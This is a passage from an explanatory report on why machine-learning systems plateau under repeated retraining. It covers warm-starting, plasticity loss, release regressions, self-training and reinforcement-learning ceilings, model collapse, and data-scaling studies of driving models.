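| ResNet, SGD | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The starting weights should matter little in logistic regression, because its loss function has a single minimum. But on the harder image sets, warm-started ResNets were several points less accurate on test images than ResNets trained from scratch, even though both fitted the training images equally well. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to lower accuracy. When Ash and Adams added the images 1,000 at a time and continued from the previous weights each round, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

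Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also had little in common with the old ones, so training had in effect discarded the old model.

Ash and Adams suspect that the old network already fits the old images, so almost all the corrections come from the new ones. Their remedy is called shrink and perturb. Before each round of training, it multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise. In a simple three-layer network, a factor of 0.6 cuts the output scores to about a fifth. The highest-scoring answer stays the same but the network becomes less confident, so the old images produce corrections again. With that factor, a ResNet in the 1,000-image experiment matched the accuracy of a network trained from scratch and trained much faster.

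These experiments used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and no schedule for lowering the learning rate. Both are standard in practice, and omitting them may have exaggerated the gap. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) used both in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*. They trained a ResNet on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes, then continued on all 100. This warm-started network reached 65.3% accuracy, against 65.9% for a fresh network. They then added a penalty for moving far from the original random weights, shrink and perturb, a faster learning-rate schedule, and less frequent use of the easiest and hardest old images. With these changes, the continued network matched the accuracy of fresh training with up to 2.7 times less computation, not counting the computation used to train the old model.

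Lyle and colleagues found that growing weights are one reason retraining stalls. A step of fixed size changes a network less when its weights are larger. If a network's outputs do not depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling that size cuts the effective learning rate of plain gradient descent to a quarter. The team held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then the same whether the network had started with 10%, 50% or all of the images.

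For language models, whether reusing a smaller model's weights helps depends on how long training continues. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) examines enlarging models to about twice their size and then training them further. Reusing the weights tended to help up to about 20 training tokens per parameter, but with longer training, starting from scratch became preferable.

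A developer can test for warm-start damage by training a fresh model on the same data and comparing it with the warm-started model on unseen cases. If the fresh model does clearly better, the stall comes from the inherited weights. The test requires a full training run, so a team that continues from old weights to save money may put it off.

### Loss of plasticity

Over many rounds of training, a network can also lose plasticity, which means it gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. Later tasks were no harder than early ones. The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in early tasks, but by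 the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

A second experiment looks more like a data engine, because all the old data stayed in the training set. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more at a time, using augmentation, a learning-rate schedule and other standard techniques. Up to about 40 classes, continuing to train the same network worked better than retraining from scratch. After that it worked worse, and at 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of one trained from scratch.

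The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by trial and error. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings hadn't changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

Many units in these networks had gone dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input, and others had become near-duplicates. Penalising large weights helped in many cases, and so did shrink and perturb. The team's own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least-used units to random values during training. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. In the 100-class experiment, continual backpropagation entirely removed the loss of learning ability.

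Benchmarks may overstate how much networks lose their ability to learn in practice. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most benchmarks switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. When they blended each task into the next, such as by replacing old examples a few at a time, networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. A carmaker that adds some new clips to a large archive is making a similarly gradual change.

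However, gradual change does not remove the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Copies of all the models, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually learned more slowly. For three of the smaller models, this happened even when they were trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

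The decline began later in larger models. The number of five-billion-token blocks before it began was roughly 0.000013 · *P*<sup>0.83</sup>, where *P* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger can train for about 6.7 times as long. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, more than three times the size of the largest model in the fit, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with earlier work by other researchers, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens. The measured declines were small compared with the differences between languages. The result is a reason to check large models after long training, but it does not show that they stop learning.

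A check for lost plasticity has to measure learning itself. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the signs they examined (weight size, dormant units and abnormal attention patterns) tracked the decline in every model. In one model, the weights grew while its ability to learn Vietnamese was still improving. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training cannot improve it as effectively as it would a freshly initialised one. Engineers can test this by training a copy of the current model and a fresh network on the same unfamiliar task. If successive versions of the model learn the task more and more slowly, plasticity is falling.

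Dohare and colleagues report that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train a new one from scratch. The new network doesn't inherit damage from earlier rounds of training, so a long stall in a product retrained this way needs another explanation.

### Releases that fix and break

A network can also fail at things it once did correctly. Catastrophic forgetting is one reason. It differs from loss of plasticity because the network may still learn new things well. But even a model retrained from scratch on all the data can get some cases wrong that the previous model got right.

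*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is a case that only the new model gets right. Suppose a driving system fails 1,000 of 10,000 test scenes, and a new release fixes 100 of those failures but breaks 90 scenes that used to work. It now fails 990 scenes, so accuracy has risen from 90% to 90.1%, which looks like a plateau on a chart of overall accuracy. Without the 90 new failures, accuracy would have reached 91%. A customer whose daily route includes one of the broken scenes now has a car that drives worse there, despite the 100 fixes elsewhere.

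Each release fixes 100 scenes and breaks 90, so ten releases make 1,000 repairs and introduce 900 new failures, reducing the number of failing scenes only from 1,000 to 900. Even the gain from a single release is uncertain. If each of the 190 changed scenes were equally likely to be fixed or broken, the two counts would typically differ by about 14 by chance, more than the observed difference of ten.

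*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that flips happen because ordinary training reduces the average error without ensuring that any particular case stays correct. Two networks with the same average error can draw their boundaries in slightly different places and so classify cases near the boundary differently. The paper describes a similar regression in security, where an update makes a model vulnerable to manipulated inputs that the old one resisted.

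Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which trains the new model to agree with the old one. It gives extra weight to examples the old model classified correctly, so that the new model is less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. Using an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined, as the old model further reduced negative flips, the cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. It did so without lowering the new model's accuracy. These results are for image classification. In driving, one changed decision alters every scene that follows, so matching the old model frame by frame might prevent fewer of these errors.

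To spot this cause, engineers need to keep the result for every test case and count newly fixed and newly broken cases separately. They can also train the same design twice on the same data from different random starts. If the two models disagree on about as many cases as two successive releases do, most of the changes between releases are random variation. If the broken cases cluster in one type of scene, such as tunnels, and the share of tunnels in the training data has fallen, forgetting is more likely.

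### Failures that never reach the training set

Unlike the causes so far, a failure that no trigger detects may leave no trace in the tests that developers already run. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 mistakes a month. In 600 of them, the driver intervenes and the car sends a recording. In the other 400, the car passes too close to a parked bicycle, nobody reacts, and no recording is sent. Each round of retraining halves the first group and doesn't change the second. After five rounds, recorded mistakes have fallen by 97%, from 600 to about 19, so the company's chart shows excellent progress. But the true total has fallen only from 1,000 to about 419, and the car has almost stopped improving, since the next round will remove only about nine more mistakes.

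Collecting more data from the same triggers cannot reveal the mistakes those triggers miss. To estimate how many they miss, engineers can have people review randomly chosen drives, whether or not a trigger fired. If the reviewers find 50 mistakes and the triggers had caught 30 of them, the triggers are catching about 60% of the mistakes that people can see. This works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones, because reviewers might have to watch thousands of hours of driving to find one. For rare mistakes, engineers can stage known failures in a simulator and check whether the triggers fire, though this covers only the failures somebody has thought of. A second detector also helps if it uses different evidence, such as laser scanner data or insurance claims.

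Retraining can also stall when the loop collects the right scenes but the labels omit what the model needs to learn. Suppose labellers mark every stationary car at the kerb as "parked", including the 5 in 100 whose drivers are about to pull out. A network that classifies all of them as parked scores 100% against the labels, but a car that relies on the network fails to anticipate those 5 pulling out. A million more images labelled the same way would not correct this. If an earlier version of the model supplies the labels, training also treats that version's omissions as correct.

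A system with this fault gets a nearly perfect test score while customers keep reporting the same failure. Engineers can check for the fault by showing a person the labels without the pictures and asking what the car should do. If the person cannot tell, the labels contain too little information for a planner that receives nothing else.

Sometimes the missing information is also absent from the input, as it was when Tesla's network had to judge motion from single images. Inputs that look alike then get conflicting labels, and error on new examples levels off no matter how many the company collects. If 5 of every 100 cars that look the same pull out, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time. Two people who label such cases independently will tend to disagree, and they should agree more often once they see video from the seconds before and after.

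Examples that a network gets wrong in every round deserve this check before anyone discards them. Verwimp and colleagues sped up training by rarely showing the network the hardest tenth of its old images, reasoning that it never learned them anyway. That makes sense if the images are mislabelled or very unusual. In a driving system, though, the hardest tenth could contain the scenes whose labels lack the one detail that matters.

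## Why do systems that learn from their own output stop improving?

Self-training means training a model on answers that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Developers of language models use it because good worked solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive. A self-training loop gets most of its material from the model itself, whereas a carmaker's data engine keeps bringing in scenes nobody has recorded before. New information enters the loop only through the questions and whatever checks the answers. Models tend to improve quickly at first, then much more slowly within a few rounds.

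In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a typical loop to teach small language models to answer questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first trained a model on 1,000 solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so that it learned to reason in writing before answering. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to each of about 8,300 other questions, for which it had been given none, and a program kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer. The team then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these and DeepSeek-R1's 1,000 solutions, and this new model wrote the solutions for the next round.

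The team ran the same loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over three model sizes and both subjects, accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Loss of plasticity can't explain the slowdown, because every round started from the original weights.

Reinforcement learning combines the filtering and the training. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and a small training step makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process may repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

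### Sharpening what the model can already do

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model solves 60 on half its attempts, 20 on one attempt in twenty, and the last 20 never. If it tries each problem once, it gets 31 right on average. Training on correct answers makes them more likely, and at best the model learns to solve the first 80 every time. It then has nothing more to learn from, because it never produces a correct answer to the other 20. With ten attempts per problem, the model would find correct answers in the first round to only about eight of the 20 problems it rarely solves.

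Researchers call this process sharpening. Real models have less definite limits than the example suggests, since practice on one problem can help a model learn a step it needs for another. Still, Zhong and colleagues' results partly fit the idea. After three rounds of the team's best version of the self-training loop, a model with seven billion parameters scored 70.5% on the medical questions. The same model scored 74.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it had not learned all it could from the questions on its own. On school mathematics, though, the self-trained model scored higher, with 92.5% against 87.8%.

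In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get past this limit. They collected problems that a model had failed all eight times it tried, showed it the final answers, and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. They kept the reasoning only if the model could use it to reach the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to complete its own partial solutions, removing steps from the end until only the question was left. The improved model wrote new reasoning for the next round. The table shows average scores, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

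| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

The third-round declines of the two Qwen models may be chance. The average score weights all six tests equally, so a single answer on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, changes it by more than half a point. The decline of Llama, the weakest model, is more convincing because its score on GSM8K, which has roughly 1,300 test problems, fell from 80.5% to 73.3%.

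Liu and colleagues looked at the training problems that stayed unsolved. In one, a juggler starts with three objects and adds two a week for five weeks. Qwen2.5-7B was given the correct answer, 13, but calculated 11 and marked the given answer as wrong. On another attempt it calculated 11 and wrote 13 anyway, so neither attempt contains reasoning worth learning. About a tenth of the unsolved problems had wrong answers in the dataset. For example, one problem asks what a patient spent on pills in 14 days, but the dataset's answer is the cost for a single day.

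### When the model checks itself

All these experiments compared the model's answers with known ones. When nobody knows the answers, developers often treat the model's most common answer as correct. In a method called R-Zero, for example, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer then counts as correct, and training makes it even more common. To avoid questions that are too easy or too hard, R-Zero keeps those on which roughly half of the answers agree, which makes it especially prone to this error.

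In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds with R-Zero, a self-training method. Its accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Performance with five other self-training methods also rose, levelled off and declined.

A weak checker does little harm in a single round. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the known answers with majority votes, average accuracy after one round was 68.6% instead of 69.2%. The damage probably builds over many rounds, because each wrong vote changes the model that votes next.

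*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades elsewhere. It also concluded that stronger checkers produce larger improvements, with formal proof checkers the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work the weakest. The sample is weighted towards very recent papers, most of which other researchers have had little time to test, but R-Zero's decline fits the pattern.

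### Fewer ideas and too many easy examples

A loop can also stop improving because the model's answers become more alike. At several points in the R-Zero run, Wang and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each of the same 500 unseen problems.

| Round | Single attempts correct | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
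| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After round 4, single attempts succeeded less often, and the share of problems solved at least once also fell. If the model had only become more consistent, single attempts would have improved and that share would have stayed the same. The loop trains on the typical answers from the previous round, so unusual approaches disappear, including some that would have solved harder problems. Wrong votes may also have caused part of the decline, and the experiment does not separate these two causes.

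Wang and colleagues found a way to detect the problem early. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the text of the next round. A difference near zero means the next round contains almost nothing new. In all six methods, the difference fell close to zero between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two such rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule.

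The filter also narrows the data toward easy questions. If the model attempts each question ten times, a question it solves nine times adds nine solutions to the next training set, while one it solves once adds one. Zhong and colleagues found that most of their training examples came from easy questions. Even with their seven-billion-parameter model, more than 500 questions had no correct solution after ten attempts each.

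For nearly 70% of the questions the model failed on every attempt, at least one attempt had reached the right answer midway and then moved on to a wrong one. Zhong and colleagues cut these attempts off at the right answer and had the model respond immediately, which produced more correct solutions to hard questions. They also removed solutions that repeated themselves.

Zhong and colleagues ran their main experiments for three rounds, and ran a further test on the medical questions for five rounds with the smallest model. Two standard methods improved and then declined. Their own method kept improving, but by less each time, and its gain from round 2 to round 3 was already down to one question out of 1,273. They take this as a sign that self-training has an upper limit, although their changes clearly delayed the decline.

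A flat score on one skill can hide a decline in others. One standard method, IRPO, trains a model to prefer its own correct solutions to its incorrect ones. Zhong and colleagues used it to train a model on school mathematics. Over three rounds, the model's mathematics score stayed between 91% and 92%, while its score on medical questions fell from 52.6% to 41.3%.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

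Reinforcement learning also uses up a model's variety, and researchers have measured the cost. Policy entropy, *H*, describes how widely a model spreads its choice of the next token. The quantity *e*<sup>*H*</sup> is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among, and it equals 1 when the model always makes the same choice. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the test score *R* followed

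*R* = −*a* · *e*<sup>*H*</sup> + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and training set. The score rises as the number of options falls. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7. A model choosing among 1.8 tokens on average scores 34%, and one choosing among 1.35 scores 43%. When the number reaches 1, the score is 50%, and training stops there because the model no longer produces different answers to compare.

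This ceiling can be raised. Cui and colleagues found that a small share of tokens caused most of the fall in entropy. Limiting the updates on those tokens kept more variety in the model and led to higher final scores. The formula also does not describe every loop. In the R-Zero run by Wang and colleagues, policy entropy fluctuated and did not predict the decline.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, related the score to computing power instead. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fitted the results with an S-curve:

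*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the score before training, *A* is the ceiling, and *C* is the computing power used so far. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60%, and achieve half of the gain after 1,000 hours. If *B* is 1, it scores 52% after 4,000 hours, 57.6% after 16,000 and 59.4% after 64,000. Late in training, the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−*B*</sup>, the same kind of power law with a floor that describes learning from more data.

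Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part. They also found that many popular refinements to the training method mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some choices changed the ceiling itself, and a larger model had a higher one. A curve of this kind therefore predicts where one model and one training recipe will level off, but not what a different recipe would achieve.

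Some runs collapse, which neither formula allows for. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. An automatic grader gave each program a reward of one or zero. In one run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin saw the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random starts, and in a three-billion-parameter model.

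The problems and the grader stayed the same, so neither a change of task nor mistaken votes can explain the collapse. In Lin's interpretation, training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model to brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards. Penalties for changing the model's weights too much did not prevent the collapse.

Lin then ran ten short training periods, each starting from the result of the last. With plain REINFORCE, the larger model finished at 11.8% on average. It reached 22.2% when Lin stopped each period near its expected peak and carried the best version forward. GRPO, a more modern method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, reached 20.7% without early stopping. Even with GRPO, the model lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of a typical period. These averages come from only three to five runs per method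 and vary widely, so it is uncertain whether early stopping or GRPO works better. The much longer and more predictable runs of Khatri and colleagues suggest that sudden collapse results from an unstable recipe and is not inevitable in reinforcement learning.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning about generated data concerns a loop without a checker. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. When the generated text entirely replaced the original, each generation predicted real text less well than the one before. Rare content disappeared first. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

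Sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose each model trains on 1,000 examples and then generates the next model's training set, with each situation's probability equal to its share of those 1,000 examples. As with Hutter's memorising learner, a one-in-1,000 situation has a 37% chance of being absent from the first set. Once it is absent, no later model can generate it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% by the fifth set and 84% by the tenth.

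Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. They solved this exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy measurements. The test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generated set replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first round if the sets accumulate. With accumulation, the training set in round *i* also contains *i* − 1 earlier sets, so the noise added in that round contributes only 1/*i*<sup>2</sup> as much to the squared error as the first round's noise, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches 1.64. They found the same contrast in small models of text, images and molecules.

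Developers don't usually replace all their real data. Carmakers keep their archives, and Zhong and colleagues returned the original 1,000 solutions to the training set in every round. Most systems can therefore avoid model collapse. But accumulating data only stops the error from growing. Neither team filtered the generated data for correctness, so the models received no new information to improve them.

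### Loops that start again

Some loops have kept improving after they seemed exhausted. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes one called SOAR, built to solve ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. SOAR's language model writes 3,000 Python programs per puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones, and a computer runs them all on the example pairs. With a fixed model of seven billion parameters, success levelled off after about 5,200 attempts.

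The team then trained the model on its own programs. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose answers are the grids the program produces. Relabelling each failure as a solution to that other puzzle gives the model varied examples even from puzzles it can't yet solve. In one comparison, a larger model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before retraining, 34.7% after training on its correct programs alone, and 36.5% after training on a mixture of its best and worst programs with relabelling.

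After each round of training, the search levelled off at a higher point than before. Over four rounds, the share of training puzzles solved rose by between 19 and 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains shrank in later rounds, and the models' solutions to puzzles they had already solved became more alike. Pourcel and colleagues do not know whether the slowdown comes from their method or from a deeper limit.

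Learning from its own output explains only part of the smallest model's gain in SOAR's most impressive result. That model improved from 14.25% to 36.25% on a separate set of test puzzles, but training on its own programs raised it only to 19.9%. Training on programs pooled from five different models raised it to 33.0%, and two further rounds of practice on the test puzzles, without their answers, supplied the rest. Most of the improvement came from other models, which had found solutions this one had missed.

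*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) restarts a stalled loop by changing the information its controller receives. The controller, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, decides what training data a smaller model needs, writes or downloads that data, retrains the model and reads the new test score. The experiment ran this loop separately for each of eight tests of reading long documents and following instructions. When the agent received only the overall score, progress stalled at an average of 66.4.

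In the second version, the system checked for a plateau, defined as three straight rounds with a smoothed gain below 0.1 points per 10,000 added examples. At the first plateau it gave the agent more detailed scores, and at later ones it added harder questions and related tests. With the same starting data and a similar amount of added data, the average reached 73.7.

In one case, the detailed scores showed that 31% of answers on two of the reading tests ran too long and broke off before the end. The agent traced the problem to recently added examples that, unlike the older data, gave answers without written reasoning. After the agent rewrote these examples to include reasoning, the share of overlong answers fell to 8%, and the two test scores rose from 87.2 to 90.3 and from 66 to 69. The model had already been capable of better answers, but the overall score had not shown the agent what was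 wrong.

The experiment also showed that training data can remain useful after it stops improving the score it was made to raise. On one reading test, examples that required finding eight hidden items had almost stopped improving performance on questions of that type, but they still raised the score on questions with two hidden items by 2.1 points per 10,000 examples.

Each of these scores is the best version's result on the same test the agent was trying to improve, which inflates the scores of both systems. An agent with a more detailed view also has more chances to fit a test's quirks. However, the refined system also beat a standard one on a separate set of seven tests, by 42.3 to 35.7. The loop does not learn purely from its own output, because a stronger model chooses and writes the data. It still counts as self-improvement under the broad definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language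 Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which allows outside models to take part as long as the loop runs without people.

### Limits of the method and limits of the experiments

A loop with fixed questions, a fixed checker and a fixed number of attempts will eventually run out of useful examples, whatever the size of the model. It can select only from the model's own answers, and it learns nothing from a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Majority voting adds an error that grows worse with more rounds. These limits come from the method, and developers can relax them by supplying harder questions, a better checker or data from another source. When Wang and colleagues added selected outside examples to a loop that had stopped improving, the model's average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

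We can infer much less about large models from the point at which progress stopped in these experiments. EvoCoT ran for three rounds on models with at most eight billion parameters, and progress stopped partly because the models could not explain some answers even when they saw them. A stronger model might be able to explain most of those answers. Lin's collapses also occurred in small models trained with simple methods. SOAR's models had up to 123 billion parameters and their gains slowed too, so size alone does not remove the problem. But reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had helped end an apparent slowdown in language models before these experiments, so ceilings in small models and short runs are weak evidence of a general limit.

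Some systems may seem to have stopped improving only because they make too few attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 1% chance of finding a correct answer in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Developers can test for this by sampling far more answers to the problems that the model never solves. If some of those answers are correct, more computing power could restart progress without any change of method. Otherwise, further progress probably requires information that the model does not have.

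## What do experiments with driving models show?

Several companies and universities have measured how much driving models improve with more data by training the same design on increasingly large samples of recorded driving. Most of these models learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning, from examples that pair what the car's sensors recorded with what the human driver did next.

Researchers test the models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model receives part of a recorded drive and predicts the path the car took next. The score is the distance between the predicted path and the human's, and the prediction doesn't affect the model's later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car. If it steers slightly too far left, its next view is from further left, and it has to continue from there. Open-loop tests are easier to run because they need no simulator. However,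 they penalise a model for passing an obstacle on the right when the human passed it safely on the left, and they count an error of 30 centimetres towards a cyclist the same as one of 30 centimetres on an empty road.

### Predicting the human's path

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, published the first large study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a model on six samples ranging from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest covering about 30,000 hours. The model uses seven cameras and a laser scanner to predict the next six seconds of driving. On 1,300 test drives, its average distance from the human's path followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188 and no floor. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take 40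 times the data.

At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used ten data sets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their main model has 18.4 million parameters and predicts three seconds ahead from a single front camera. They measured how far the predicted position was from the real one at the end of the three seconds. With the largest error set to 1, the fitted curve was

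error = 0.543 + 1.358 · *h*<sup>−0.396</sup>

where *h* is the number of hours of training data. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, and 0.543 of that is the floor. More data could remove only the other 0.038, which is 6.6% of the remaining error.

The actual error at that point was 91 centimetres. The table shows how much more driving the model would need to reduce the error further. Naumann and colleagues calculated the hours for the first three rows, and the last two rows follow from their formula.

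| Cut in error | In centimetres | Further hours needed | Total data compared with the largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 4,000 | 1.5 times |
| 3% | 2.7 | 29,000 | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 4.6 | 273,000 | 34 times |
| 6% | 5.5 | About 3.6 million | About 440 times |
| 7% | 6.4 | No amount is enough | |

The lower rows are far outside the measured range, and the team's own check shows how risky that is. The team fitted the curve to data sets of up to 2,048 hours, then used it to predict how much data the model would need to reach the errors measured with larger sets. The curve predicted 4,793 hours for an error that had actually taken 8,192, and a similar curve for turns alone predicted 2,789. Both curves were extrapolated by a factor of four, whereas the 5% row requires a factor of 34.

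The floor also depends on the network. A larger model with 31.5 million parameters needed about 3,000 hours of driving to match the smaller one's error at 8,192 hours. A team that trusted the table might collect a huge amount of driving when it needed a bigger model. Collecting the driving might be easy for a carmaker, because a million customers who each drive an hour a day would total 273,000 hours in less than seven hours.

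In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo increased model size and data together. They drew on 447,000 hours of human driving and trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The models take in the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users, rather than images, and predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

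Baniodeh and colleagues plotted loss against computing power and looked for the best combination of model size and data at each level of computing power. With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The loss followed a power law plus a constant. They don't know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or faults in the experiment, such as overlapping examples and the limited information the models receive about each scene.

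### The same kinds of model in a simulator

Better prediction often fails to produce better driving, and two newer studies add to the evidence. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models on samples from about 90,000 short scenes in Waymo's public data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, used the artificial towns of the CARLA simulator. Its models imitated a rule-based program that has full information about the scene.

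| Study | Closed-loop test | Result as training grew |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 100 scenes reconstructed from real drives | Gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, while navigation and efficiency kept improving |
| Naumann and colleagues | Two highway scenarios with little traffic | The distance driven before leaving the road stopped growing at about 1 km, after 256 hours of data |
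| Jeon and colleagues | Unseen scenes without traffic lights | Imitation models approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues | 220 short routes | Gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes for one type of planner but not for another |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 30-second scenes with simulated traffic | Failures kept falling as computing power grew |

The contrast is clearest in the NVIDIA study, where the fitted prediction error fell by 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours of training data, but the cars drove no further. Neither making the training images look more like the simulator nor enlarging the part of the network that plans the path helped.

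One explanation is that small errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed what happens when a model's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a trip consists of *T* decisions, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε in situations that human drivers get into. A mistake can put the car somewhere the human drivers never went, such as halfway over the edge of the road, so the training data do not show how to get back. In the worst case, the model then gets every later decision wrong. A mistake on the first decision therefore results in *T* wrong decisions, a mistake on the second results in *T* − 1, and so on. When mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong decisions per trip is about ε*T*<sup>2</sup>/2.

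If a car makes one mistake per 10,000 decisions and never recovers from it, a trip of 1,000 decisions contains about 48 bad ones on average. A trip twice as long contains about 187, nearly four times as many. If the car always recovered within ten decisions, the averages would be only about one for the shorter trip and two for the longer.

The squared growth is an upper limit, and many small steering errors do no harm. Still, more data can improve prediction without improving driving, because extra recordings of competent driving make ε smaller but few of them show a car that is already drifting off the road.

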